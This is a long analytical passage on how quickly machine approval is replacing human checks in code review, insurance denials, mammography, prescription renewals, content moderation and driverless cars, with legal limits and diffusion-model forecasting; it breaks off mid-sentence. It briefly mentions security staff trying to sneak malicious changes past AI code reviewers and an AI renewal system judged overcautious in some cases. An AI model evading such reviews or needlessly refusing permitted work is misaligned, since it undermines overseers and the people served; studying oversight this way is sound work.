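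By August, machines were approving some of Anthropic's code. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes a system that sorts the company's code by risk and keeps strict human approval for some entire codebases. Elsewhere, the system logs each automated approval with its reasons, and people review a sample weighted toward riskier changes instead of approving each one before it is merged. New AI reviewers start by posting comments that a person has to approve, and security staff test them by trying to get malicious changes past them.

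In October, the team that builds Claude Code described its review process in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). One AI review looks for bugs and another for security problems, and any unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without any increase in the rates of reverts or incidents. If those rates rise, the team concludes that it hasn't saved any human time, because people will have to spend that time repairing the damage.

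So far the guardrail has held. From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that programmers reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The team also tests code more before anyone opens a pull request and releases changes gradually, so the lower rate may not be due to the classifier.

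The main reason for the change was volume. In Anthropic's largest shared repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, the number of changes merged per day rose twelvefold, from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. If people had reviewed every change in May and couldn't review any more than that per day, they could have covered only about 8% of the changes in September. The rest would have had to wait or be merged without human review.

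Reviewing code also teaches people how it works, so they learn less when machines approve some of the changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team has a complete mental picture of the code. Adams and colleagues think Meta is losing little knowledge so far, because the changes RADAR handles differ from the ones people usually review, but they expect this could change as RADAR covers more. The loss wouldn't show up in revert rates for some time, if at all.

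### Approval becomes a product

Until September, an organisation that wanted machines to approve code generally had to build its own system or buy one from a specialist. On 1 September, GitHub let its AI reviewer, Copilot, submit approvals that satisfy a repository's approval rule (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default. Administrators can allow it for a whole company or one repository, and can limit it to certain files (Smith, *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, 2026). For example, a team could let Copilot approve documentation but still require people to approve payment code.

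Anthropic followed in November with Claude Ship, whose agents review, fix and approve pull requests for business customers (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Claude Ship for GitHub Pull Request Review and Fixes*). Eight months earlier, the company had left approval to people. Smaller suppliers offer similar features. Greptile, for example, sells automatic approval of low-risk changes but advises customers not to use it for every pull request.

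The method has also reached PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building AI models. In May, PyTorch (2026) announced plans for an open version of RADAR, but still didn't accept unreviewed AI-generated code in its main repository. The resulting system, GreenLight, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). The May plan restricted automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files in question, so the project was relying on its trust in the author as well as in the machine.

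### Most teams still review by hand

These examples come from organisations that chose to publicise what they had done. A November survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, covered a broader group of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). In it, 47% said their organisation relies on AI agents to review code the agents themselves wrote, but 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it.

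Both answers can be true, because a change can have both kinds of review. Together they suggest that in late 2026 machines were mostly adding to human review rather than replacing it. Some of that human review may be shallow. In the same survey, 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

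CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. It benefits from findings such as 45% of respondents naming review capacity as their biggest bottleneck. The 82% figure less obviously helps CodeRabbit, though it could be a sign of a large market. People who answer a survey about AI code review may also not be typical of programmers.

A shortage of reviewers doesn't always lead to machine approval. Apache DataFusion, an open-source database project, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Many had apparently taken little effort to write, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes how the project kept human review but changed its process so that reviewers no longer spent far more effort on a pull request than its author had.

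Lamb often sees AI-generated code that works but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. A check for bugs might not catch that. The systems at Vercel and PyTorch wouldn't solve DataFusion's problem either, because they don't automatically approve changes from unknown authors. Machine approval has advanced furthest where the organisation already trusts the person responsible for the change.

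### A step in each organisation

Within a single organisation, the move to machine approval appears abrupt. At Vercel, no pull request could skip review until the third phase began, and in the first week of that phase 61% of low-risk changes skipped it. The figure for the whole experiment was 57%, so almost all of the change happened in that first week. Fitting an S-curve to these numbers would give a takeover time of a few days, but that would only measure how long it takes to change a rule.

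Any later rise in an organisation's machine share will probably come in further steps, reaching a level that depends on how much code the organisation considers low-risk. Vercel is extending its system to more repositories, and Meta doubled the share of changes that could pass that stage when it moved its threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile.

An S-curve would appear only across many organisations that take these steps at different times, as in the threshold models described earlier. Several causes in those models are already visible. Vercel switched after studying its own reviews. The software company Rewind copied others, and its *Review is the bottleneck now* credits two companies, including Intercom, with publishing the method first. GitHub's new setting is an outside influence that reaches many organisations at once.

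Unless GitHub turns its setting on by default, the setting should spread more slowly than automatic approval of commands did in Claude Code, because each administrator has to turn it on.

### What an estimate of speed would need

The published figures don't yet add up to a curve:

| Source | What it reports | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phamous and colleagues | 58% of pull requests in one repository at Vercel | The rest of the company's code |
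| Intercom | Over 19% of pull requests in its two main codebases | Comparable figures for later dates |
| Adams and colleagues | 331,720 changes merged by RADAR | The total number of changes at Meta |
| Wang | A classifier that requires no person, one or two | The share of changes in each group |
| Kerner | 82% say developers review most or all AI-generated code | The share of changes that nobody reviews |

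These numbers should not be read as a trend. Intercom's 19% and Vercel's 58%, for example, come from different companies, so the difference between them doesn't measure change over time. Firms also tend to publish successes. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports 500 AI-approved changes at the marketing software company Customer.io without a production incident, but a firm that tried the same thing and gave up would have less reason to write about it.

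GitHub is best placed to produce better data because it hosts pull requests for a very large number of organisations. Since November, customers have been able to read their Copilot review settings and identify Copilot's output automatically, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). Researchers could use such records to count machine approvals in public repositories, but would need help from GitHub or its customers for private ones. Approval records may not show whether a person made the decision, as Manji found in an audit of merges at the financial technology start-up Bashi AI (*Who Approved This?*, 2026).

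To make a defensible estimate, researchers would choose a group of organisations without knowing whether they used machine approval, then follow them over time. They would count the same thing in each organisation, preferably the share of merged changes that once needed a person's approval and no longer do. They would have to exclude new kinds of change that agents make and people never reviewed.

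The group would also have to be large. Suppose two separate surveys of 377 organisations each, taken eight months apart, found that the share letting machines approve code had risen from 4% to 12%. If every organisation eventually did so, the log-odds formula would give a takeover time of about 2.5 years. But with so few adopters in each survey, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 5 years through chance alone. Surveying the same organisations both times would narrow this range, as would a third survey.

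Researchers would also have to estimate the ceiling separately for each organisation, for example from the share of its changes that touch payments, security or other code it reserves for people. Suppose half of all organisations let machines approve 60% of their changes, the other half let them approve none, and all make the same number of changes. The overall machine share would then level off at 30%. Counting the organisations that allow machine approval would put the ceiling at 50%, and averaging Vercel's and Intercom's figures would leave out organisations that kept human approval.

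## How far law, liability and trust limit replacement outside software

A software company can usually decide which code changes a person must approve. In medicine, insurance and driving, lawmakers, courts, licensing boards and insurers also influence what a person must approve. Their influence matters most for the ceiling on machine share, on which the four views differ most. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to keep that ceiling well below 100% for consequential decisions, while the pessimists expect it to depend only on what firms stand to lose.

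### What each limit does to the curve

A legal duty can directly cap the share of decisions that machines make. If a law reserves 10% of the decisions in a task for people, machines can't lawfully make more than 90%, however good they become.

Professional licensing mainly affects when replacement can start. In the US, only licensed professionals may prescribe medicine, so a company needs a new law or a waiver before its software can renew prescriptions.

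Under the threshold rule, liability affects a firm's decision to switch because it changes how much the firm loses from a mistake. In the earlier example, where machine checks improve each year and firms switch at different times, each firm would switch about seven months later if courts made it pay twice as much for a machine's mistakes, and two years later if it had to pay ten times as much. So liability delays replacement while machines keep improving, and limits it permanently only if they stop improving.

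Insurance can speed up or slow down the replacement of human checks. A policy that covers an AI system's mistakes turns an unpredictable loss into a known premium, which makes it easier to drop a human check. An exclusion leaves the firm with the whole loss. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Many firms buy similar policies, so new wording could affect them all at once, much as changing a default setting does in software.

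Public trust mostly affects how fast replacement happens, since a publicised accident can put off organisations that would otherwise have copied early adopters. Distrust can also slightly lower the maximum share of cases that machines take over. If 5% of patients always insist on seeing a doctor, and the provider lets them, machines can take at most 95% of cases.

### Two European rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to avoid decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them about as seriously. An automated loan refusal can be such a decision. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation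 must still let people have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

Where no exception applies, Article 22 requires an effective human check. According to the Spanish regulator's guidance, a person who routinely accepts the software's output doesn't provide one. The EU's highest court went further in 2023, ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. But the exceptions allow a high machine share. A bank whose customers had all consented could let software decide every loan and have a person review a decision only when the applicant asked. If 3% asked, the machine share would be 97%.

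Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

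This requires effective oversight, but it doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Elsewhere, a firm could probably comply by having trained staff monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier. That law moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products such as medical devices.

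### Who may deny an insurance claim

US health insurers often require approval before they pay for a treatment. By August 2025, Arizona, California, Indiana, Maryland, Nebraska and North Dakota had laws requiring a clinician to review a claim before an insurer could reject it, according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025). RISE's *AI health insurance laws* counts seven more state laws in 2026 on AI in coverage decisions.

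These laws are worded differently, and the wording determines whether a nominal check would be enough. The table draws on summaries by the American Medical Association for Nebraska and Texas, PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* for Washington and Utah, and the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) for the federal rule on private plans within Medicare.

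| Rule | What it requires | Would a nominal check satisfy the wording? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | AI can't be the sole basis for a denial on medical grounds | Possibly |
| Federal Medicare Advantage rule | A clinician with suitable expertise must review decisions about medical necessity | Possibly |
| Texas, SB 815 | Software can't make a denial, even in part | No |
| Washington, SB 5395 | Only a licensed clinician may deny on medical grounds, after evaluating the patient's history | No |
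| Utah | The reviewer can't rely solely on another source's recommendation | No |

Washington's law took effect on 11 June 2026. Utah's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reviewers to use independent medical judgement, according to *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's Payer Issues).

The state laws mainly restrict denials, so software can often still approve claims. If an insurer receives 1,000 requests and would approve 900, software could handle up to 90% of the decisions. Restricting denials is sensible because a wrongful denial mostly harms the patient, so the insurer has less reason to prevent it than a wrongful approval, which loses the insurer's own money.

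A clinician may sign a denial without having considered the claim. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Reviews that quick might satisfy a law that only required a clinician to decide, but they would be hard to defend under Washington's law.

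States can't enforce the stricter wording without evidence of how clinicians work. Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit the tools, Washington requires annual reports on denials made with AI, and Maryland has required quarterly reports of adverse decisions since June. Regulators could spot a sudden rise in denials from these reports, but they would need review times or a careful second look at a sample of files to find out whether anyone had read them.

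### Second readings in the MASAI trial

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software in the AI group estimated each woman's risk from her images, sent low- and intermediate-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two, and helped the radiologists interpret the images.

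Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. False positives didn't rise significantly, and the reading workload fell by 44.2%.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, is a better sign of missed disease. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that these were 12% less common in the AI group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse.

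If workload means the number of readings, 100 mammograms took about 112 readings instead of 200, so only about 12 in 100 had a second reading. This fits the estimate in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. Machines had replaced nearly nine tenths of second readings, but the machine share per mammogram was still zero because a radiologist read every one.

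The trial is much stronger evidence than hospitals had when they adopted older computer-aided detection. It shows how well this division of labour works, but not how fast hospitals will adopt it. It also didn't test removing the first reader. A smaller Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to doing so. AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, with a margin of error from 7% fewer to 4% more, which met the study's standard for being no worse. Radiologists still met to discuss suspicious images before any patient was recalled.

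National rules can limit the same technology to very different degrees. Germany's screening programme requires two independent radiologists to read each mammogram, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was higher with AI (6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it), but the software couldn't replace either radiologist. As long as Germany keeps this rule, the machine share of second readings there will stay at zero, even if the software performs as well as it does in Sweden.

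### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances. A patient photographs an old label or pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. The system then recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company if it kept to a contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

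The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces doctors' involvement in three phases. The last column counts only checks by doctors:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors review | Machine share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | 0% |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | 0% |
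| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month | At least 90% |

The machine share stays at zero in phase two, but a doctor who spots a mistake may no longer be able to stop the patient from taking the medicine. In phase three, pharmacists can still refer a renewal to a doctor. If they check each renewal properly, the machine share is much lower than the table suggests.

In the pilot's first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company's headline figure of 97% uses a looser standard, counting a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors accepted it. Doctors thought the system had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it didn't approve.

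Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes later data that journalists obtained, in which both doctors disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 renewals. A doctor could block such renewals in phase one, but nobody would be checking in phase three, and 250 cases are too few to tell how often they would happen then. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewal among 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%.

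The change has been slower than the company hoped. In July, it expected to move soon to fully automated refills (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). But according to Deseret News (2026), phase one ends only after 250 refills in each of nine drug classes, or at least 2,250 in total. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. If only completed refills count, phase one would take nearly three years at that rate, but the agreement lasts 12 months.

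Nobody yet knows who will pay for mistakes. The health law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible, but courts haven't decided whether an AI company has the same responsibility. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, and the agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. But Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to a medical journal article that Nonalgorithmic describes. If those terms are enforceable, the company has less to lose from ending the reviews early.

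Professional opposition hasn't stopped the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it immediately, complaining that the state hadn't consulted the board. The state set up a joint working group instead. By October, the state's pilots involved four companies, and two health systems had signed on, as Bruce reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026). One new pilot lets an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne, but a doctor must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

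### Content moderation and the DSA database

In content moderation, the law largely lets software make the first decision. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms must give reasons when they remove or restrict what a user has posted, but a person needn't make that decision. If the user complains, qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which software alone can't make. If software removed 1,000 posts, 20 users complained and a person checked each complaint, software alone would have handled 98% of the removals.

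The DSA should make this share unusually easy to measure. Article 24(5) requires platforms to send their decisions and reasons to a database run by the European Commission, as *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains. Each entry classes the decision as not automated, partially automated or fully automated, and also records whether software first found the content, according to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023). The share of entries marked "fully automated" is therefore the closest any of these fields has to an official figure for the share of decisions made by machines.

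Platforms haven't applied the labels consistently. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared the early entries of eight social media platforms with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies about automation. In one case, none of the entries were labelled fully automated. In another, the two sources agreed only if partial and full automation were treated as the same.

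That difference can triple the measured share of decisions made by machines. Suppose a platform labels 30% of its decisions fully automated, 60% partially automated and 10% not automated. The machine share is 30% if a moderator considers each partially automated decision, but 90% if the moderator only wrote the rule that the software applied. The published share could therefore change because decisions were relabelled, even if people's work stayed the same.

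The database also covers only decisions to restrict content. It omits posts that software examined and left up, some of which moderators might have removed. Even with perfect labels, it could show only the machine share of restrictions, not of all moderation decisions.

### From safety drivers to remote staff

A safety driver sits in a self-driving car only to oversee it and take over if it makes a mistake. Regulators have controlled when companies could remove safety drivers. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering a service to the public. Waymo opened rides without safety drivers to the general public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, more than a decade after Google began the project.

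People still help driverless cars remotely. When a car's software can't determine, for example, whether a road is closed, it can send the question to a remote worker. In November 2023, Cruise said that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars used this help 2–4% of the time. These figures imply that each assistant was busy for 30–80% of a shift. In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Each assistant covers fewer active cars when some of the fleet is parked.

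This ratio shows how much labour companies have saved, but it is a poor measure of how well people can catch mistakes. A safety driver can brake when the car fails to detect a pedestrian. A remote assistant who responds only to the car's requests for help won't prevent that accident, because the car won't send a request about a pedestrian it hasn't detected. Replacing safety drivers with these assistants therefore removes much more oversight than replacing them with remote staff who watch the road all the time.

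A regulator can also reverse the change quickly, as California did with Cruise's driverless cars. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks later, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the US. When it returned to autonomous testing in 2024, it put safety drivers back in the cars. Waymo kept operating without safety drivers, so the accident set back automation at one company but didn't end it across the industry.

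### Ceilings can rise and fall

Legal limits on replacement can change. The AI Omnibus delayed Article 14 without abolishing it, but even a delay matters if adoption is fast. Suppose the machine share in some high-risk task was 5% in August 2026. By December 2027, when the duty starts, the share would reach about 27% with a takeover time of three years, but only about 9% with a takeover time of nine years. The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when its duties start, unless their design later changes significantly, so some of that early growth could fall outside the rule for years.

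The Omnibus also exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act, although the Commission can add similar requirements under separate machinery rules, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition with limited exceptions. A separate proposal would have weakened the article, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that EU governments removed that change from a draft compromise. Utah's waiver lowered a duty more directly, but only for one company and one task.

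Other changes add human checks, such as the 2026 state laws on insurance denials. A more general change applies to AI companies themselves. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

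This commitment is voluntary, so it is weaker than a legal duty, and it applies to companies rather than to their agents' individual decisions. Auditors who examine how a company controls its agents won't approve each command or code change, so their work could leave the machine share unchanged. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people will do more auditing as they approve fewer actions. But an auditor who found a machine check inadequate might persuade the company to restore human checks across a whole product.

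### Which limits are likely to last

The law limits replacement most firmly where it reserves a decision for a person and requires that person to exercise judgement. Washington's rule on insurance denials does both, and the EU's rule on content moderation complaints comes close. Both rules cover only a small part of the work, so machines could still handle more than 90% of all claims or moderation decisions. Germany's double-reading rule is also firm for now, but results like MASAI's give the authorities a reason to relax it.

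In driving and prescription renewals, regulation seems to have delayed replacement more than limited it. Regulators made companies wait, or made them begin with a person checking everything, but then allowed or planned for most of those checks to end. Second readings of mammograms probably fit the same pattern in countries that follow Sweden's approach. A low machine share in these tasks today is weak evidence that the eventual share will be low.

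Rules that only require a clinician's review, or that bar AI from being the "sole basis" of a denial, are the easiest to satisfy with a nominal check. An insurer could keep its clinicians and report a machine share of zero even if they approved nearly every denial the software proposed. Article 22 and Washington's law prohibit this in principle, but a regulator that sees only signatures can't tell whether anyone is obeying them.

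## What early data can and cannot forecast

A manager or regulator who wants to know how long a human check will last usually has data from only the first part of an S-curve. Griliches fitted many of his curves for hybrid corn to nearly finished changes, so those curves describe how the changes happened. Predicting the rest of an unfinished change also requires an estimate of the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens, and substitution and diffusion models have a poor record of estimating it.

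### How Marchetti's energy forecasts turned out

Before using their energy model to forecast, Marchetti and colleagues fitted its curves to data from 1900 to 1920 alone and compared the results with the following 50 years. The largest error they reported was about 7%, despite a depression and a world war. The pattern was so regular that they suspected the energy system was following a schedule.

The forecasts soon went wrong. Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, compared Marchetti's predictions with the world's energy mix at the end of the twentieth century. The last column here comes from the 2026 edition of the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*:

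| Fuel | Forecast for about 2000 | Actual share, about 2000 | Actual share, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oil | 25% | 37% | 33% |
| Natural gas | 52% | About 25% | 25% |
| Coal | 10% | About 25% | 28% |

Natural gas was expected to take over from oil and coal, but from the mid-1980s the three fuels' market shares hardly changed. Devezas and colleagues cite the energy researcher Vaclav Smil, who suggested several causes that were not visible in the earlier shares, including a revival of coal, the troubles of nuclear power and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

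Even supporters of the method now accept that the original picture failed. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, calls it "unquestionably no longer valid". He dates the first deviations to the mid-1960s, more than ten years before Marchetti published, and says proponents kept dismissing them as temporary.

Modis gets straight lines again by treating coal and oil as a single competitor, because both are heavy polluters. Devezas and colleagues instead combine oil with natural gas, because companies extract and transport them in similar ways, and they add energy efficiency as another competitor. If researchers can make a model fit by regrouping the fuels, a good fit is weak evidence for its next forecast. Using data up to 2020, Modis predicted that the world would use 332 exajoules of coal and oil in 2025. The Energy Institute puts the figure at 367,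 about 11% more, although changes in the statistics may explain part of the gap.

The earlier example in which mixed checks peak and then lose more than half their share within two years uses Marchetti's model, so it calls for similar caution. Mixed checks could instead hold a steady share for decades, as oil, gas and coal have.

### The size of the bias in early estimates

The energy forecasts could have failed only because the world changed, but early estimates can be wrong even when the model is right. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) studied this problem in the Bass model, which attributes adoption to outside influence (p) and imitation (q).

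One study re-estimated the Bass model for 12 innovations as more data came in. When the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, p rose by about 15%, and q fell by about 10%. The estimates changed by about the same amounts in simulations where adoption followed the Bass model exactly, apart from random noise. In conditions typical of marketing data, the estimates of the ceiling and p could each be 20% too low, and the estimate of q 30% too high.

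With the typical values from before, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, and a true ceiling of 100%, the biased estimates would be p = 0.024, q = 0.494 and a ceiling of 80%. A forecaster using these estimates would expect adoption to take 7.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, when it would really take 9.5. They would also expect a fifth of human checks to survive, when none would.

Estimates from early data would tend to make the shift from human checks to AI agents look faster but less complete than it is. A more flexible model doesn't necessarily help. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added more parameters to models of six innovations, the estimates shifted even more as new data arrived. They concluded that the biases were large enough to make long-term uses of such models problematic.

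### Why the ceiling stays hidden

A logistic curve combines a growth term, which dominates at first, with a damping term, which slows growth as the share nears its ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data contain plenty of information about growth but very little about damping. After the midpoint this reverses, and new data mostly help to estimate the ceiling.

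Forecasters who fit such curves too early often predict that growth is about to slow. A July 2020 paper predicted a worldwide total of about 14 million Covid-19 infections. By September 2021, when Sandberg and colleagues wrote, there had been at least ten times as many. For decades, forecasters have also predicted that world oil production would soon peak.

*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes the same tendency in curve-fitting software, which flattens the curve as early and as low as its settings allow. The review advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling, and notes that some researchers trust no ceiling estimate made before the midpoint. Estimates made after the midpoint can still be quite uncertain. Modis had data on total world energy use going back to 1860, which covered 62% of the curve, and his 90% margin of error for the ceiling was ±14%. A similar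 margin around a 70% ceiling for machine share would run from 60% to 80%.

The earlier example, in which machine share rises from 5% to 20% in a year, shows how much this matters. Each row below is a logistic curve that passes through both readings exactly:

| Ceiling | Second reading | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% | 54% | 85% | 96% |
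| 60% | 20% | 44% | 56% | 59% |
| 40% | 20% | 35% | 39% | 40% |

The 60% row can be checked using the ratio of the agents' share to what remains below the ceiling. This ratio rises 5.5-fold, from 5/55 to 20/40. Another 5.5-fold rise the next year brings it to 2.75, which gives a share of 60% × 2.75/3.75 = 44%. Three years after the share reaches 20%, people would still make about 41% of decisions with the 60% ceiling but only 4% with the 100% ceiling.

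A third reading would help, but it wouldn't settle the question. A share of 44% could mean that the ceiling is 60%, or that the ceiling is 100% and the log-odds slope has fallen by about a quarter. Small errors in the readings also affect the forecast. If the first reading should have been 4% or 6% instead of 5%, the forecast for the following year with a 100% ceiling would be 60% or 50%, respectively, instead of 54%.

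All of this assumes that the curve is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which growth is purely exponential until the share reaches half its ceiling, then slows. If machine share grew fourfold a year in this way, the data up to 20% would be identical for any ceiling of 40% or more, so even perfect measurements couldn't show which ceiling applied. Early data would also reveal little about when, or whether, other organisations would follow if the first to drop human checks were unlike the rest.

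Forecasters therefore have to estimate the ceiling from evidence other than the curve itself. For AI adoption in general, Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, scores how much of each industry's work AI could take on, then lowers the score where regulation forbids some uses, by about a quarter in healthcare services. His method is more useful than the scores, because many of them are his own judgements.

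A ceiling can also move during adoption. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models each technology as growing logistically toward a ceiling that rises as related technologies develop. For instance, better sandboxes might let firms trust machine checks with riskier commands. When the model includes investment, too much of it can produce irregular booms and busts instead of a smooth S-curve. This is a theoretical result about technologies in general, but it is a reason not to assume that machine share can only rise.

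### Four speeds for AI adoption

Early data are better at revealing speed, provided that they measure the right thing. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, needed a speed for the adoption of AI agents and compared several sources. The takeover times here follow from the log-odds formula:

| Measure | Speed per year | Takeover time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-related share of US job postings, 2019–2026 | 0.13 | 34 years |
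| Firms using any kind of AI, 2017–2025 | 0.25 | 18 years |
| Gupta and Kumar's own setting for agents in the San Francisco Bay Area | 0.85 | 5 years |
| Gartner's projection for agents in business software | About 2.1 | 2 years |

The job postings measure demand for workers with AI skills, which could stay low even if every firm used agents. The survey of firms covers all uses of AI, including older statistical tools. A logistic curve also fits both series poorly, explaining 39% of the variation in the postings and 70% in the survey, which has only nine yearly data points.

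Gupta and Kumar chose the speed of 0.85 rather than estimating it from data on agents. They chose it partly because it lies between the survey figure and the Gartner one, but so do 0.5 and 1.5. Their exposure scores had essentially no relationship with changes in employment in 2023–2024 (a correlation of −0.04). They argue that this was too early for effects to show, and point to a clearer difference between industries in 2025. Interest rates and the recovery from the pandemic could explain some of that difference.

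The highest speed comes from a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the share of business applications containing AI agents would rise from under 5% in 2025 to 40% by the end of 2026. Gupta and Kumar treat this as eightfold growth, which gives a speed of about 2.1, the natural logarithm of 8. Fitting 5% and 40% to a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% instead gives a speed of about 2.5 and a takeover time of 1.7 years.

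Gartner's other forecasts show how much depends on the definition. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites its predictions that by 2028 a third of business applications will include agentic AI and agents will make 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously. The first prediction seems to contradict the 40% forecast for 2026, unless Gartner means something different by "agentic AI". The 15% figure is closer to a machine share, but it may include many decisions that people never checked. Gartner also expects firms to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

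Gupta and Kumar's results also show how a threshold can exaggerate a difference in speed. They count an occupation as at moderate risk once its score passes 0.35. For the Bay Area in 2027, 2.5% of occupations pass at a speed of 0.40 and 87.3% at a speed of 1.20, a 35-fold difference. But adoption, calculated from their formula, is 69% at the slower speed and 89% at the faster one. Many occupations score close to the threshold, so a modest change in adoption moves most of them across it. A forecast that human checks will "disappear" once machine share passes some level could be just as sensitive.

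The four speeds are most useful as a range of possibilities, from about two years to more than 30. None of them measures how quickly organisations are dropping human checks.

### How long human checks would last in three roles

The following calculations show how long human checks would last if certain assumptions held. They aren't forecasts, and the cases have no probabilities attached. The start is the date when machine share reaches 10% of its ceiling, as in the corn study, and all starts fall on 1 January. The date when the share reaches a given level is

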